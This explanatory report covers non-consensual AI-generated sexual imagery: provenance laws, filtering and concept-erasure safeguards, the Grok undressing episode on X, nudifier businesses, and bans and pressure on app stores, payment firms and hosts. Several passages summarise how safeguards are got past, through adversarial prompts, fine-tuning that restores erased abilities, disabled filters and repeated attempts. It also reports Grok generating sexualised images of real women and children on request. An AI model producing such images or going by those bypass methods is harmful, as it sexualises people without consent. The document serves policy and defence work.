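California's AI Transparency Act goes further on platforms. From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to check whether content carries provenance data that follows a recognised standard. This could reduce the gaps that Indicator found, but it doesn't require a platform to block a marked sexual image. Since 2 August, the Act has also required generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden mark, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*,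 2026). Most small nudifiers would fall below that threshold.

A later stage could help women like Stella. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* summary, cameras and other capture devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must let users add a hidden record to what they capture. If Elena's wedding photo had carried one, she could show the police or her employer the original next to Mark's picture, which has the same face, pose and background. The record wouldn't prove that his version was fake, but she would have evidence beyond her own word.

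## Can image models be made to refuse?

A watermark can identify Mark's picture of Elena only after he has made it. A tool that refused to make the picture would protect her earlier. It would also help prevent the picture from being re-created, without anyone having to find Mark or the file.

Developers can keep sexual images out of the training data, remove a finished model's ability to generate them, block requests for them, or check uploaded photos and generated images. The first two methods change the model itself, so every copy carries the change. The others are separate programs, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

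### Leaving sexual images out of the training data

An image model learns to draw from huge numbers of captioned pictures. If hardly any of them show nudity, it draws naked bodies badly. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions of its open-weight Stable Diffusion models, released from August 2022, on a web collection that contained pornography. For version 2.0, released that November, it filtered out adult material. The technical report for SDXL, a later model released in July 2023, gives no details about sexual material in the training data.

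In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues counted what users had done with each generation on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models adapted to sexual content.

| Model | Adult material in training data | Modified versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions per non-sexual version | Search results for sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 | More than 179,000 |
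| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | More than 300,000 |

Users made about 200 times as many sexual versions of 1.x as of 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and less sexual use, but note that changes in design or taste may also have contributed.

The ratios in the table show that users also dropped version 2.x for non-sexual purposes. Dividing the number of sexual versions by the ratio gives about 75,700 non-sexual versions of 1.x and 930 of 2.x, a drop by a factor of 81. Relative to the non-sexual versions, sexual ones became only about two and a half times rarer. The filter may have driven people away, since one Reddit user wrote that the community had abandoned the model because it couldn't produce sexual content. The filter made version 2.x much less useful for abuse, but those users still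 had 1.x on their computers, and SDXL arrived eight months later.

Filtering can also fail. Alibaba reported that it had filtered all the training data for its open-weight video models, yet Kamachee and colleagues found that these models dominate sexual video communities. Alibaba has not explained how its filter worked. Users can also give a filtered model the ability to make sexual content by training it further on sexual images, though this takes more effort than downloading a model that already has that ability.

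Even a perfect nudity filter would not prevent all of the abuse, since many Grok users asked only for revealing clothes or a costume. A model trained only on ordinary photographs can still generate images of people in bikinis.

### Removing the ability from a finished model

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit a trained one. These methods, called concept erasure, adjust the model's parameters so that a request for nudity, for example, produces something else.

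In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied seven erasure methods, including their own, to an older version of Stable Diffusion. They then briefly trained each edited model further on four photographs of a dog, the sort of harmless customisation many users do. The table shows how often prompts meant to produce nudity succeeded before and after the dog training. The researchers had optimised the adversarial prompts to get around the erasure.

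| Erasure method | Standard prompts, before | Standard prompts, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier methods | 28–52% | 50–83% | 76–94% | 89–95% |
| A method that also learns from images | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| A method designed to survive further training | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| The researchers' own method | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

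With most of these methods, teaching the model to draw a dog brought back much of what the developers had removed. The two methods designed to last did much better, but adversarial prompts still succeeded at least a quarter of the time.

These failure rates are probably too high. The researchers counted a picture as a failure if software detected any of nine kinds of exposure, including bare feet, armpits and bellies. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that the same software often flags images that are censored or not explicit. The increases after retraining are more reliable, because the researchers used the same detector before and after.

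Someone who wants sexual images would retrain the model on sexual images, not on pictures of a dog. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that no erasure method, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against that, and *TEA* (2026), another erasure paper, leaves such retraining outside its scope. Developers can at least make such retraining harder, since Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit images.

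Developers can also erase a specific person from a model. *VisualErase* tests this with Taylor Swift. Erasure might give some protection to women famous enough that a model can generate their faces without a photo. It would not help Elena, because the model gets her face from the wedding photo Mark uploads.

### Checking requests, photos and pictures

A company that runs its model on its own computers can put several checks around it. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data before releasing the model in April 2022. It also blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, scanned the generated images, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got the model to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale against particular people.

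Other large services, such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, now typically refuse plain requests to undress a woman in a photo, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. A service that refuses a plain request may still produce the image for someone who keeps trying. The developers whom Microsoft sued, for example, got its services to produce sexual images of celebrities.

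Filters on typed requests catch explicit words, but a request to change someone's clothes or pose can look harmless if the filter doesn't check whose photo is being edited. About three quarters of the abusive Grok conversations combined two or more kinds of edit, and Fontana and colleagues conclude that filters that check only for sexual keywords or nudity would miss much of the abuse. They recommend checking the whole exchange, including the original photo and the finished picture, before anything appears in public.

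A service could check uploaded photos and refuse any edit that sexualises a real person, without establishing whether that person agreed. This would also block people who want to sexualise pictures of themselves, but few of the Grok users in Fontana's study claimed to be the person shown.

Repeated attempts weaken any filter that works most of the time. If a filter misses 5% of abusive requests at random, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

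1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 14% for three attempts and 64% for 20. A service that suspends an account after three refusals therefore gets far more protection from the same filter than one that lets the user keep going.

None of these safeguards work once someone has downloaded the model. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion with a filter that blocked sexual images, but users switched it off. When the abuse began, the company had no accounts to suspend and couldn't recall the files. In 2025, adapting an open-weight model to depict a particular person could take as little as 15 minutes on a home computer, according to *Deepfakes on Demand*.

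Developers cannot withdraw a model's parameters once they are published, so their only chance to find these problems is before release. Kamachee and colleagues suggest first running a new model as a hosted service to see how people misuse it. They also looked at the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and found no mention of testing whether further training could make the models produce sexual images.

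### What happened when X restricted Grok

Grok shows how quickly the operator of a closed model can expand or restrict what everyone can do with it. Its image-editing feature launched on X in December 2025, and users increasingly asked it, in public replies, to undress people in other users' photos.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analyses 20,000 images that the European non-profit AI Forensics collected, all generated by Grok on X between 25 December and 1 January. Image-recognition software classified 53% as showing someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images supported this figure. Four in five of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Nearly everyone who mentioned Grok in a reply was writing under someone else's post.

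Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January, and estimated that 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children. The New York Times (2026) made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Both totals may include images of invented people and of users who asked for pictures of themselves. But if one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million showed a real woman who hadn't agreed, that would be 180,000 images, about four times the number of videos MrDeepFakes had accumulated over more than five years by late 2023.

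On 9 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced a further restriction, which blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*) and applied to subscribers too (TechSpot, 2026). By then Ofcom had opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

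AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the one independent before-and-after count, reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. This was before X's announcement or on the same day, so the block can't explain the whole fall unless X had switched it on early. The limit to subscribers may account for much of the fall. Subscribers had generated 22% of images before 9 January. If they continued at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, there would now be 22 images for every 100 generated before, and the number showing minimal attire would have dropped from 53 to about two.

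The actual fall was probably smaller, because some people will have paid to continue. The count also has no comparison group, and the investigations may have deterred users as much as the filters did. But a loss of interest is unlikely to explain the fall, because on 8 January, the day before the first restriction, a researcher cited by Kamachee and colleagues counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour.

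The restrictions did not cover all of the company's services. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website, which is separate from X, was still producing far more explicit material, and that on 20 January people could still use Grok to sexualise images of individuals. Reuters then found that Grok was still making non-consensual sexualised images of people, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

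The best measure of what remained on X comes from Fontana and colleagues, who found that in February and March about 3% of the public conversations in which Grok generated an image contained a fulfilled request for an intimate image of a real person. This figure isn't comparable with AI Forensics' 53%, which counted everyone in minimal attire, whereas Fontana's team counted only confirmed requests. The team can't say whether the rate had fallen, because they have no earlier data and X had refused them access under the EU rules for researchers. Later in the year, researchers told WIRED that the filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced undressing images of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

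A small group of users accounted for much of the remaining abuse. The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts. The 170 accounts with more than one case produced 56% of the total, and the nine most active produced a fifth. If X had suspended each account after its first case, and nobody had opened a new one, there would have been at most 839 cases, or 45% fewer. The reduction could have been larger, because the study sampled only some of each user's conversations.

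### Where the banned models went

*Deepfakes on Demand*, by Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of Oxford, found 34,439 downloadable models of real people tagged "celebrity" on Civitai by the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times in total over about two years. The paper examined 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face more closely, and 96% depicted women. One person whose model was tagged "celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

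Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual example pictures of real people but not the models that could produce them. Its ban on photorealistic models of children appears to have worked better, since Hawkins and his co-authors found none. This suggests that a site can keep out models when it is determined to do so.

Civitai first banned requests depicting real people from its paid request board in August 2024. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* found that such requests continued afterwards. Over the 15 months studied, 289 requests concerned real women and 31 concerned real men. The site was supposed to display a notice on these requests saying that only non-sexual images were allowed, but the notice was missing from ten of the 24 openly sexual ones. Most requests on the board were for add-on files, not finished pictures, and people can use these files to make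 new images long after the site has deleted the request.

In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai extended the ban to the models themselves. In an organised effort, users archived more than 5,000 models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose rules also prohibit sexual content made without consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting by 404 Media that some of the models stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

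The 5,000 rescued models were about 15% of the celebrity models that the Oxford researchers had counted, and probably a smaller share of those on Civitai at the time of the ban, since users were adding some 2,400 a month in late 2024. By this measure, most of the celebrity models did not reappear on Hugging Face. But people who had already downloaded models kept them, at least one other site archives Civitai's files, and some 4chan users began making private versions. The rescuers may also have chosen the most popular models, which would then account for much more than 15% of the use.

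Hugging Face also hosts ready-made tools, called Spaces, that people can use in a web browser without installing anything. In July 2026, AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools there with a plain request to undress a woman, and seven complied. Only 3% of the tools it audited moderated their own output.

AI Forensics then set up its own tool, which recorded requests without producing images. It received more than a thousand requests in a week, although nobody had advertised it for sexual use. Nearly three quarters were sexual, and 83% of those asked to undress the person in an uploaded photo, so roughly six in ten of all requests were for non-consensual synthetic imagery or something very close to it. Almost 7% of the sexual requests targeted a child. These proportions probably don't apply to image editing in general, because people who try an unknown editing tool may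 already have been turned away by better-known services.

Defenders of open repositories reply that Hugging Face does not build these tools or sell them for this purpose, and that the same reasoning would make any cloud company responsible for its customers. This defence is reasonable for stored files, which people can copy and host elsewhere anyway, but weaker for Spaces, where the tools run on Hugging Face's own service. The company could require an output check on every image-editing Space, similar to the one X imposed on Grok.

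### Whether safeguards only move the abuse

People whom Gemini turns away can still look for a tool built on an open-weight model. Kamachee and colleagues reject the conclusion that safeguards are therefore pointless, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They cite research on film piracy, which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14% even though the copies were still online. They also note that many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if easy-to-use tools refuse them.

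The evidence supports refusals on hosted services. Sexualised images on X fell sharply within days of the first restriction, and nothing in the counts indicates that everyone who made the millions of images in early January learned to run their own models. A refusal may also be enough to stop people who act on impulse. But nobody seems to have tracked what the users X turned away did next. Extending Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's weekly counts through January 2026 would show whether 4chan's request board grew in the week that X restricted Grok.

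Much less evidence supports safeguards inside open-weight models. When Stable Diffusion 2.x would not generate sexual images, users went back to version 1.x or waited for SDXL. A filter in one new model would have more effect if every developer of a comparable model also applied one, because people would then have only older, less realistic tools.

The need to retrain a model deters only people who would have to do it themselves. If restoring a filtered model's ability to make sexual images took a skilled person 40 hours, that would stop nearly everyone who wants such a picture of a colleague. But the operator of a nudifier with 10,000 customers would do the work only once, which is about 14 seconds of work per customer, and Mark would never notice that the original model would have refused him. Safeguards in the model would therefore do little to protect Elena from him while nudifiers remain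 easy to find, the problem the EU's ban on them is meant to address.

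## Do bans on nudifying apps and pressure on the companies that carry them work?

The operator of a nudifier can hide his name, but he relies on advertising platforms, search engines, payment firms and web hosts that anyone can find and sue. The EU has banned nudifiers since 2 December 2026, and Britain has passed a similar ban. American officials and campaigners have pressed Apple, Google, Meta and the payment companies to stop dealing with nudifiers. This pressure has led to the removal of many apps and advertisements, but nobody has shown that fewer people use nudifiers as a result.

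### What a nudifier sells

Gibson and colleagues examined 20 nudifier sites in July 2024 by reading their menus, prices and terms, without uploading anyone's photo. Eighteen offered to undress the person in a picture automatically, nine could also put her into a sexual scene, and five could change her clothes, for example to lingerie. Within a year, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users*, a growing number of nudifiers could turn one photo into a short explicit video.

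The cheapest paid plans cost an average of 31 cents an image, ranging from 6 cents to $1. Eight sites made a first nude picture for free but blurred or watermarked it, and seven removed watermarks only for customers on the most expensive plan. Half of the sites mentioned that users need the consent of the person shown, but none checked whether they had it.

Five sites sold access to their software for $20 to $299 a month, which let other people open nudifiers under their own names. Closing one reseller leaves the supplier running, but closing the supplier could disable several sites at once. Eight sites also paid a share of their revenue to affiliates, people who bring in customers through a personal link. The sites that disclosed this share paid between a quarter and a half. One prominent service claims its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, though Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*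 could not verify this. If the claim is true and the affiliates received 40%, the highest rate the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports for such a programme, the customers they brought in spent $6.5 million.

Graphika, the Institute and Indicator have estimated how many people use these sites. Most of the figures are approximate because they come from models of web traffic.

| Period | Sites counted | Traffic per month |
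|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 | 24 million unique visitors |
| 2025 study | 31 | 21 million visits |
| October 2025 | 10 leading sites | More than 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 largest of 181 | About 54 million visits |
| October 2026 | 10 most visited | More than 38 million visits |

The last three rows do not show a trend, because the lists contain different sites and the Institute also counted face-swapping and general editing tools that lacked safeguards. The most useful comparison comes from Indicator, which reports that visits to the ten sites in the third row rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025. In that time MrDeepFakes closed, the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law and Meta began a crackdown on nudifier advertising. Visits might have risen faster without these events.

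### Many sites, few suppliers

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed 181 sites and found that 104 used the website-protection company Cloudflare and 28 used the hosting company Vercel. These two companies could therefore disrupt nearly three quarters of the sites without anyone identifying the owners. The Institute stresses that the companies may not know that nudifiers use their services.

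Targeting suppliers has a precedent in email spam. Gibson and colleagues cite research in which investigators brought a spam network to a halt after finding that three banks handled all of its profits.

Dropping a site hurts it only for as long as it takes to find another supplier:

share of the year offline = times dropped × days needed to move ÷ 365

If Cloudflare drops a nudifier once and the operator takes two days to move to another supplier, the site is offline for about 0.5% of the year. If a supplier drops it every month, it is offline for 6.6%. If every other supplier also refuses it, the site stays offline, so the next supplier's decision matters more than the first one's. The Institute found that most nudifiers use standard software that lets them move quickly, and concluded that lasting disruption would need several suppliers to act together.

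### The European ban

The EU now prohibits anyone from selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The wording that Jarovsky quotes requires consent "for that generation or manipulation", so consent to one image does not cover another. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

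The ban exempts systems with adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). It therefore also applies to general image generators and chatbots that lack such safeguards (Koever 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Anyone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model counts as the provider of a new system and is liable for it, so the operator of Mark's nudifier could not blame the model's original developer.

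National authorities enforce the ban. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency does this, and Koever reports that it has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on AI. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

A large fine has little effect on an operator nobody can find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could identify only 14 companies behind the sites in its survey, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. The ban may have more effect on the operators' suppliers. Before 2 December, a web host in the EU could treat a nudifier as a customer with an unpleasant business, but the nudifier's product is now illegal.

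*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudifying sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. Journalists at Indicator uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six produced a nude image for free. At least two sites appeared to send photos to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

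A first-day test can't show whether the ban works, because regulators had had no time to act. The test picture also shows a woman who doesn't exist, so the ban doesn't protect her. But a nudifier can't reliably distinguish such a picture from a real photo. Most of these sites seem to have no safeguard except a checkbox asking whether the user has consent, so they would probably accept Elena's photo too. Researchers can't check this without uploading a real person's picture to an abusive service. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators inspect how the sites process images, or legally protect tests that use pictures donated by volunteers.

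Visitor numbers would give a better measure of the ban. In October the ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU and about 32 million from elsewhere. If visits from elsewhere grew by a quarter over the next year while EU visits stayed at 6.3 million, the ban would probably have prevented about a fifth of EU visits, which would otherwise have grown to about 7.9 million. Comparing only EU visits before and after the ban would not show this effect. The comparison with other countries should leave out Britain, which has its own ban, and it would miss EU visitors who hide their location.

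### The British ban

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to supply a nudification tool. In August, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue wrote that the Act's effect was not yet clear. Offences don't always take effect when an act receives assent. Parliament passed the offence of creating a synthetic sexual image of an adult in 2025, but it needed a separate order and took effect only in February 2026.

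The Institute's survey could serve as a baseline. On 1 April, 163 of the 181 sites were accessible from Britain, and the ten largest had received about a million visits a month from there during the winter. Since July 2025, Britain has required sites that show pornography to verify that their visitors are adults, but more than eight months later only two of the 163 nudifiers did so. A ban that relies on operators to comply is likely to fail in the same way, unless the authorities can block the sites or persuade their suppliers to drop them.

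### App stores

Apple and Google approve every app in their stores, so they could refuse nudifiers more easily than most intermediaries could. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. Both companies removed most of them. In July the San Francisco city attorney sent letters about 13 apps.

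In between, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores for common nudifier terms and found numerous apps in March but none in June. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reports that by October both stores had blocked searches for several explicit terms, including "nudify" and "undress", but apps that could undress people still appeared under ordinary terms for photo and video editing. The Institute's June result may therefore reflect blocked search terms more than the removal of apps.

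For the October test, the project created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and switched on parental controls for one account in each pair. It searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps returned for each, using AI-generated pictures of women. The four accounts had access to 135 apps that could undress someone or place them in a sexual image, and parental controls made little difference. Developers largely set their own age ratings, so many of the apps were listed as suitable for teenagers. Both companies also showed the accounts advertisements for nudifying apps.

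The project reports that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals cover all uses of the apps, some of which are general photo editors or face-swapping tools. The apps in the October investigation averaged about 41 million downloads and $29 million in revenue each, compared with 7 million and $1.1 million in January, probably because the later list included some very popular general-purpose apps. Nobody has published what share of the revenue comes from nudifying.

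In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) treats the whole $3.9 billion as money Apple and Google made from such apps. But that figure is the apps' revenue, from which the stores take a commission, and much of it may come from people who never used the apps to undress anyone.

Three days after the project asked Apple for comment, the company added an explicit ban on apps that generate non-consensual intimate images. It also tightened its rules on hidden features, because some developers add a nudifying function after Apple has approved the app. Google said it had suspended rule-breaking apps and restricted related search terms.

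About two weeks later, WIRED reported a network of more than 400 apps that appeared to offer everyday functions but could be used to make sexual deepfakes. Some of WIRED's evidence may predate Apple's new rule, so the report doesn't show that the rule failed. The project could test the rule by repeating the October searches with the same accounts.

Removing an app from a store doesn't remove it from people's phones. Apps that Apple and Google had taken down continued to work on the test phones. Someone who installed one last year could probably still use it until the developer or its web host switched it off.

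### Advertising

In June 2025 Meta announced measures against ads for nudifying apps and sued to stop a Hong Kong company from running them on its platforms. Indicator found more than 25,000 such ads on Meta's platforms during 2025. At least 9,156 of them ran after 10 September, which is about 37% of the total in less than a third of the year. These figures show no sign of a decline, though Indicator may have searched more thoroughly in the autumn. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* later reported thousands more.

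Blocking every advertisement might have little immediate effect on the largest sites. Display advertising accounted for 2.7% of visits to the ten sites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysed, and social media for 3.6%. Indicator reports that the most popular services often depend on referrals from adult sites and content creators, and that many of their customers seem to return.

These percentages understate the importance of advertising. Suppose 100 customers each visit a site ten times, first through an advertisement and then by typing in the address. Advertisements would account for only 10% of the visits, even though they brought in every customer. If Meta blocked the advertisements, traffic would fall slowly, as old customers lost interest and fewer new ones arrived. The block would affect people like Mark, who already had a grudge but didn't have a nudifier until he saw the advertisement.

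Much of the promotion happens through posts and videos rather than paid advertising. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 3,674 accounts on X posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times, often in identical words. YouTube sent the ten largest sites 1.82 million visits in three months, more than any other social network, partly through videos that offered discount codes. YouTube's rules already prohibit links to sexually explicit sites, so it could remove these videos without any new law.

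The operators also fund some of this promotion themselves. Medeiros and colleagues found that Reddit mentions of one nudifier fell sharply when it gave itself the right to cancel its rewards for users. One large operator runs its affiliate payments on ordinary commercial software. The software's seller could cancel the account, which might reduce promotion on several social networks at once.

### Search engines

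Search engines bring nudifiers far more visitors than social networks do. Unpaid search results accounted for about 40 million of the 161 million visits to the ten largest sites over three months, and paid search advertisements for only 1,406. 404 Media, a technology news site, saw Google showing advertisements for such apps in 2024, so Google may since have stopped most of them. Without figures for 2024, it isn't clear how many visits any such change prevented.

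Unpaid search results don't seem to have improved. 404 Media reported in *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* that, in the Institute's 2025 study, Google, Yahoo and Bing all returned at least one nudifying tool in the first 20 results for three common terms, and Bing listed one first every time. The Institute found in its 2026 report that simple searches on all three search engines still led to such tools from the first page.

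Many of the top results are articles recommending nudifiers, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. A search engine that removed only the nudifiers' own addresses would still show these articles. By contrast, when the Institute asked six AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, for a list of nudifying apps, all six refused.

If search engines removed both the tools and the recommendations, and half of the people who now arrive through search gave up, visits to the largest sites would fall by about an eighth. Those who gave up would probably include many impulsive first-time users, while regular customers would already know the sites' addresses.

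### Payment

In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies. They complained that sellers of these tools displayed the companies' logos, and asked the companies to find and cut off such sellers. Ding and colleagues quote the letter but don't report what the companies did.

Many nudifying sites already had an alternative to cards and PayPal. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined in 2024, 17 accepted cryptocurrency, five accepted nothing else, and four gave a 10–20% discount to customers who used it. Eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. In March 2026, seven months after the letter, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found references to PayPal on 20 of 181 sites and to Visa on 19. These references don't prove that the companies handled payments, and the Institute found no evidence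 that the companies knew about these sellers.

Some operators have found other ways around the payment companies. One site with more than a million visits a month recruits people to collect customers' money through their personal payment accounts and pass it on. At least four of the 28 sites the Institute studied closely accepted Telegram Stars, a currency used inside the messaging app that people can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. In those cases, the stores indirectly help fund services that they ban as apps.

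Cutting off payments wouldn't have stopped Mark if he had needed only one picture, because many sites produce the first one free. But it could reduce abuse over time by making it harder for operators to pay for computers and affiliates, and it would deter customers who don't have cryptocurrency. Pressure from payment companies persuaded the model-sharing site Civitai to ban models of real people, but Civitai wanted to keep a mainstream business, and a nudifier that prefers cryptocurrency has less to lose.

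### Hosting and sign-in

Many nudifiers let customers log in with a Google account instead of creating a new password. Four surveys, each covering a different set of sites, show how widely nudifiers have used Google sign-in and large hosting or delivery companies.

| Date | Sites | Google sign-in | Large hosting or delivery company |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 20 | 12 (60%) | Not counted |
| July 2025 | 85 | 53 (62%) | 62 on Amazon or Cloudflare (73%) |
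| Late 2025 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 5 on Cloudflare (50%) |
| March 2026 | 181 | Not counted | 104 on Cloudflare (57%) |

The July 2025 figures come from Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. The share of sites with Google sign-in barely changed over more than a year, so Google doesn't appear to have withdrawn the service from nudifiers in general. Mantzarlis found that the largest sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google on the day the EU ban began.

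None of these companies seems to have dropped nudifiers on a large scale, so the best evidence on what would happen if they did comes from other sites. MrDeepFakes closed for good after it lost a supplier and, by its own account, its data. Kiwi Farms survived because its owner could build replacements. Most nudifiers could probably recover more easily than either site, since they have no archive to rebuild and can move standard software to another host.

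Withdrawing Google sign-in would damage a site less but be harder to get round. Some customers would have to register with an email address, and others might hesitate to give one to a nudifier. Google could also do this without taking any website offline.

### Who should decide what to block?

Campaigners want the law to make intermediaries responsible. Sherman, who works for the feminist group UltraViolet Action, argues that Apple's new rule only spelled out what its policies already prohibited, and calls on state attorneys general to pursue the stores. The timing supports her argument that the companies respond mainly to outside pressure. Both stores removed apps after the January investigation, and Apple changed its rules within days of receiving the project's questions in October.

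The Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes that British law requires social networks and search engines to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content but does not fully cover app stores. It wants the government to extend these duties to them, as the EU has done. Apple and Google describe measures against nudifying apps in the risk assessments they file under EU law. However, the Tech Transparency Project tested American accounts, and nobody seems to have checked whether European users find fewer of these apps.

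The main objection is that a company facing penalties will also refuse lawful services. If the stores deleted all 135 apps in the October test, a very large number of people would lose ordinary photo editors they have never misused. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group cited by Koever, similarly warns that making developers of open-weight models liable for every possible misuse would stifle independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. Gibson and colleagues favour pressure on suppliers but say it must spare lawful sexual expression. An adult performer who edits her own pictures could lose her payment account because a bank finds it simpler to refuse everything sexual.

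Private companies can also make these decisions without a court, a published reason or an appeal. The harm from a mistake depends on which service they withdraw. A lawful business that loses an advertisement can advertise elsewhere, but one that loses its domain or web host may disappear from the internet until it finds another. It is reasonable to let advertising platforms and search engines act on their own judgement, but to require a regulator's finding or a court order before a host takes a whole site offline.

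Blocking dedicated nudifiers carries little risk of blocking something lawful. Gibson and colleagues suggest that suppliers could recognise them by their wording, their advertisements and the number of abuse reports they receive. The Institute found sites that promised to undress "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends", which leaves little doubt about their purpose. A service for people who want sexual pictures of themselves could follow adult platforms such as OnlyFans, which verify performers' identities and compare their faces with the pictures they upload. None of the 20 nudifiers did this. The service would have to store sensitive identity records, but a woman who didn't want that could choose not to use it.

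General photo editors are harder to judge because the same app can remove a stranger from a holiday picture or make a colleague appear naked. Requiring them to block sexual edits of real people, as the EU's exception for adequate safeguards encourages, would preserve their ordinary uses. To catch apps that add a hidden nudifying feature after approval, Apple and Google could regularly retest popular image editors with generated photos, as the Tech Transparency Project did, and remove only the ones that fail.

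## Can the people who request and view these images be deterred?

Mark needed a nudifier, but he also had to decide to use it, and the members of his group chat had to decide to look at the images. Criminal laws, warnings and school lessons are meant to change these decisions. Warnings stop some people who act on curiosity or impulse, at least temporarily. There is little evidence that criminal law has reduced the number of people who make, request or view non-consensual synthetic imagery, partly because few of them have reason to expect police action.

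### How many people make and view the images

In a mid-2023 YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, 1.8% admitted making, sharing or threatening to share a "deepfake pornography" video, and 2.2% said that someone had done this to them (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, 2024). Umbach and Henry later ran a similar survey in Australia, the UK and the US with other colleagues. Hedrih (2026) summarises the results in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. The best recent American figures for teenagers come from Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026).

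| Survey | People asked | Had made, shared or threatened to share | Had viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, 2023 | 16,693 adults | 1.8% | 6.2% (celebrities), 2.9% (ordinary people) |
| Australia, UK and US, published 2026 | 7,231 adults | 3.2% | 18%, deliberately |
| United States, autumn 2025 | 1,314 people aged 13–17 | 8% had made, 9% had shared | 44%, mostly by accident |

These figures don't show that the abuse has nearly doubled among adults. The 2023 survey counted only videos, which leaves out the still pictures that most nudifiers produce, and only people who already knew something about the subject were asked about viewing. The American rate of making, sharing or threatening was 2.6% in both adult surveys, while the Australian rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%. The teenage figures cover all sexual content made with AI, including pictures of invented people.

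People may hide what they have done, but careless answers can also inflate the reported rate of something so uncommon. In the newer survey, 56% of those who had shared images said they had shared images of men and 41% said they had shared images of women, although other evidence shows that most victims are women. Careless answers or jokes among male friends might explain the discrepancy.

### Curiosity, approval and revenge

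In the newer adult survey, people most often said they made the images to experiment with the technology or to show off, and shared them for fun. But 22% of those who made them and 26% of those who shared them said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. The target was most often a current or former partner.

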